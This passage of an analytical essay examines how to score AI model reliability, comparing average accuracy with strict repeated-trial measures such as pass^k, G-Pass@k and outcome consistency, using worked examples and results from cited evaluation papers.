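The first premise is too strong, because people also hand over work that they can easily check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes, since a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Proofs in Lean are an extreme case, because the computer checks every line and a model can fail a hundred times before it succeeds without doing any harm.

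Scoring a model on being right every time makes sense for work that nobody checks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has a 70% chance of handling each request and therefore handles three in a row only 34.3% of the time.

The second premise depends on the same arithmetic. If a job has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 97.8% of the time, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's average accuracy, the whole job succeeds 64% of the time (0.978^20).

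Real jobs can go better than multiplying the success rates of independent steps would predict if a later step catches an earlier mistake, or worse if mistakes build on each other. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in 23,392 runs of agents, reliability fell faster than in proportion to the complexity of the task, which depended on both its length and its subject. If the steps were independent, each added step would lower the chance of success by a little less than the one before. One likely reason for the faster fall is that agents on long tasks rely on their own earlier work, which may contain mistakes. Humanity's First Exam can't detect this problem, because it tests single replies.

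### What the strict score adds

Suppose two models both average 97% on the exam. The first has a 3% chance of getting each prompt wrong, so it gets 16 answers in a row right 0.97^16, or 61%, of the time. The second gets every prompt wrong in 3% of the families and every prompt right in the rest, so its strict score is 97%.

Suppose that many shops use these models to count the products in 20 photographs a day, and that each shop's photographs all belong to one family. The first model makes no mistakes on 54% of each shop's days. With the second, 97% of shops never see a mistake, and the other 3% get every count wrong. Those shops would probably notice on the first morning and look for another tool. Most shops would be better off with the second model, but they couldn't identify it from average accuracy.

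So the third premise is right, at least for repetitive work, but average accuracy remains the better guide for a job made up of unrelated questions.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a general rule about repeated trials. Let *p* be the chance of success, which may vary with something the trials share, such as the difficulty of the prompt. If E means the average over that variation, then

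pass^k = E[*p*^*k*] ≥ (E[*p*])^*k*.

The two sides are equal only if *p* never varies. A large difference between them therefore shows that failures cluster, but calculating that difference requires both the average accuracy and pass^k.

On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of single attempts, and its pass^20 was 47.5%. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was nine points behind Opus 5 on single attempts but 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%. A company that compared the two models only on average accuracy would badly underestimate how much they differ in consistency.

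*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that accuracy makes a separate consistency score unnecessary only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it. Models are much closer to that limit on the easy questions of the First Exam. A model with an average accuracy of 99.9% would have a strict score between 98.4% and 99.9%, wherever its mistakes fell. The strict score is useful now, but it will add little once models reach that level.

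### Objections and replies

Critics have published little about the exam. Rojas comes closest, objecting that easy questions are a narrow slice of what people ask chatbots, so a high score is little evidence of how a model will handle a messy research question or a coding task with many steps. His own reply is that nobody is likely to trust a model with complicated problems if it can't reliably solve simple ones. But people already do when they can check the result, as with the research mathematics. A better reply is that complicated jobs contain simple steps, such as reading a number off a chart. A low score is therefore a reason to doubt a model on complicated work too, even though a high score doesn't guarantee that it will do such work well.

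Other objections follow from how the score works, though no critic appears to have published them about this exam. One is that four trials is an arbitrary number. Using more trials lowers the score of every model that makes occasional errors, and it can change which of two models scores higher. In the hypothetical comparison below, one model has a 0.2% chance of error on every prompt, and the other always fails the same 5% of families.

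| Correct trials required per prompt | Model with rare slips everywhere | Model that always fails 5% of families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 95% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 95% |
| 16 | 88.0% | 95% |

The model with rare slips wins with four trials but loses with eight. The right number of trials depends on how often a user will repeat the task, which no benchmark can measure. The choice may matter less in practice than in this example. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, scored models on sets of 4, 8 and 16 attempts at hard math problems. The results were consistent across the three sizes, and the larger sets separated the strong models better. DeepMind could avoid the choice by publishing the score for every number from one to six, since it has six trials for each prompt.

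The score is also much the same for one mistake in 16 answers as for 16 mistakes. Partial credit softens this only slightly. The harshness makes sense for work that nobody checks. If one label in a batch of 16 is wrong and nobody knows which, someone has to check all 16, which takes as long as if they were all wrong. The objection is stronger for work where a few mistakes do little harm, such as a rough count of stock.

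Steady and erratic failures also lower a model's score by about the same amount, as the two invented mug-counting models showed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that the two are very different in practice, because developers can find and fix a consistent set of failures, or put guardrails around it, but can't do either with unpredictable failures. A user who wants correct counts can't rely on either model as it stands, but knowing that doesn't help a developer decide what to do next.

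Companies also rarely depend on a single unaided reply. They give models tools, run a task again when it fails, or take a majority vote, which corrects occasional mistakes but not ones the model makes consistently. If all of Astra's mistakes were occasional and independent, taking a majority vote of three answers at each step would raise the success rate on the 20-step job from 64% to 97%. This would triple the cost, but it would be worth it for many jobs.

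Running a task again helps only if the first failure is detected. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the agents had tools, yet many failed attempts ended normally after a series of valid actions, and neither the agent's reply nor its tool use showed that it had failed. Checking the company's records afterward showed that the agent had changed the wrong thing or nothing at all.

Kelly and colleagues consider reliability just as important for agents, but it makes sense to test the model without tools first. The strict score probably understates what a well-built system can do with a given model, but a company needs to know how the model behaves before deciding which safeguards to add.

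The hardest objection to answer is that mistakes differ in cost. Suppose every mislabeled photograph costs a company one dollar to fix. The two models that average 97% would then each cost the company an average of 3 cents per photograph, however their mistakes clustered, so the company would need only the average accuracy score. The strict score suits jobs in which a single mistake spoils the whole batch.

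Some mistakes also do far more damage than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this for agents. It multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the severity of the breach, weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. It keeps the result out of its overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Humanity's First Exam, with its questions about mugs and neon signs, has no comparable way to weigh mistakes, because the same miscount could be harmless in a café and dangerous in a pharmacy. Users have to judge for themselves how much harm a mistake would do in their own setting.

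### How much a few trials can prove

A model that gets a prompt right in all six trials may still be fairly unreliable. A model with a 39% chance of error on each trial would get all six right about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, six correct trials rule out only error rates above 39%. A model that was wrong one time in nine would have about an even chance of getting all six right.

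More trials lower the limit, roughly in proportion to their number.

| Trials, all correct | Highest error rate they leave open |
|---|---|
| 6 (one prompt) | 39% |
| 24 (one family) | 12% |
| 3,264 (the whole exam) | 0.09% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The limits for a family and for the whole exam assume that every prompt has the same chance of error. But the models' mistakes cluster, so a perfect result on the whole exam would be weaker evidence about any one kind of question than the table suggests.

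Critical uses require much lower error rates than these trials could establish. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. It also cites SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety systems, which allows a probability of dangerous failure of about one in 100,000. Ruling out an error rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 correct answers in a row, or 92 flawless runs of the whole exam, and no model has yet completed one flawless run.

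Even 92 flawless runs would be evidence only about the exam's own prompts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average score. For *M* tasks with *N* trials each, the variance of the average is

(τ² + E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)]/*N*) / *M*,

where *ρ* is the chance of success on a task and τ² is how much that chance varies from task to task. Extra trials shrink only the second term. The two 97% models are opposite extremes. With six trials per prompt, the average accuracy of the model that slips everywhere has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and ten times as many trials would cut it to 0.09. For the model that fails whole families, the standard error is 1.5 points, and extra trials wouldn't reduce it at all.

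The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, and the First Exam's prompts were included partly because models failed the seeds they came from. A poor score is a good reason not to let a model do that kind of work unattended, but no score on this exam could show that a model is fit to do so.

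### Other ways to score consistency

Liu and colleagues let the user choose how strict to be. Their measure, G-Pass@k, is the chance that at least a share *τ* of *k* trials are correct (this *τ* has nothing to do with the variance above). If *c* of *n* trials were correct, the estimate adds up the chances of drawing each acceptable number *j* of correct trials:

G-Pass@k = Σ C(*c*, *j*) · C(*n* − *c*, *k* − *j*) / C(*n*, *k*), for every *j* from *τk* (rounded up) to *c*.

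When *τ* = 1, G-Pass@k equals pass^k. As *τ* approaches zero, it becomes pass@k. A related measure, mG-Pass@k, averages the results over the thresholds above one half, so the score doesn't depend on a single threshold.

Each model was run 48 times on problems from math competitions and exams, and the trials were scored in sets of 16. The models are now well out of date, but the results show how changing the threshold can affect scores.

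| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | At least 8 of 16 correct | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 41.9% | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

GPT-4o scores higher than Mistral Large when half the answers have to be right, but lower when three quarters do. At the strictest threshold it trails by more than ten points. A score at any single threshold would not show this change in ranking.

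*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* instead scores consistency separately from accuracy. If a model is right in a share *p* of its trials on a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

The table compares the measures on a single prompt with six trials. For *k* = 4, mG-Pass@k is the average of the scores for "at least three of four" and "all four".

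| Correct trials out of six | All four correct (pass^4) | At least three of four | mG-Pass@4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Outcome consistency is the only one of these measures that distinguishes steady failure from erratic failure. It is also robust to wrong answer keys, because a model that always gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key still counts as consistent. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark. When *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compared results with and without the faulty tasks, accuracy was significantly higher without them, but consistency did not reliably improve.

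The measure means little unless accuracy is reported with it, and using few trials inflates it. With five runs per task, as in that experiment, a model that succeeded at random half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2.

The experiment tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the clean airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web research and handling files. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. If the same is true on easy questions, a company can't assume that its most capable model is its most dependable.

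Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures in that framework, which also covers robustness to changes, safety, and predictability (whether a model's stated confidence matches its results). Predictability could matter a great deal for easy tasks, because if a model flagged its doubtful answers, a person could check only those. The strict score gives no credit for that. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that shares its name with Lexin Zhou and colleagues' test collection, keeps pass^k as only one of three dimensions of reliability.

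Developers may find results for individual tasks most useful, because a new version of a model could fix five families and break five others without changing its strict score. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore supplements pass^k with paired statistical tests, which compare repeated runs of the same task under two conditions to detect where consistency improved or got worse. With six runs per version, such a test would detect only large changes on a single prompt.

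Milletarì and Kundu disagree more directly with DeepMind's emphasis. They treat success on a single attempt as the central measure of practical performance, since users want a task done without having to ask again. They use repeated trials to show how consistent that success is and how precisely it has been measured. Their emphasis suits someone who asks a chatbot a few unrelated questions a day better than it suits the shops with their photographs. DeepMind could use both approaches, because average accuracy, G-Pass@k and outcome consistency all require only the number of correct trials on each prompt, which it already has for all 18 models.
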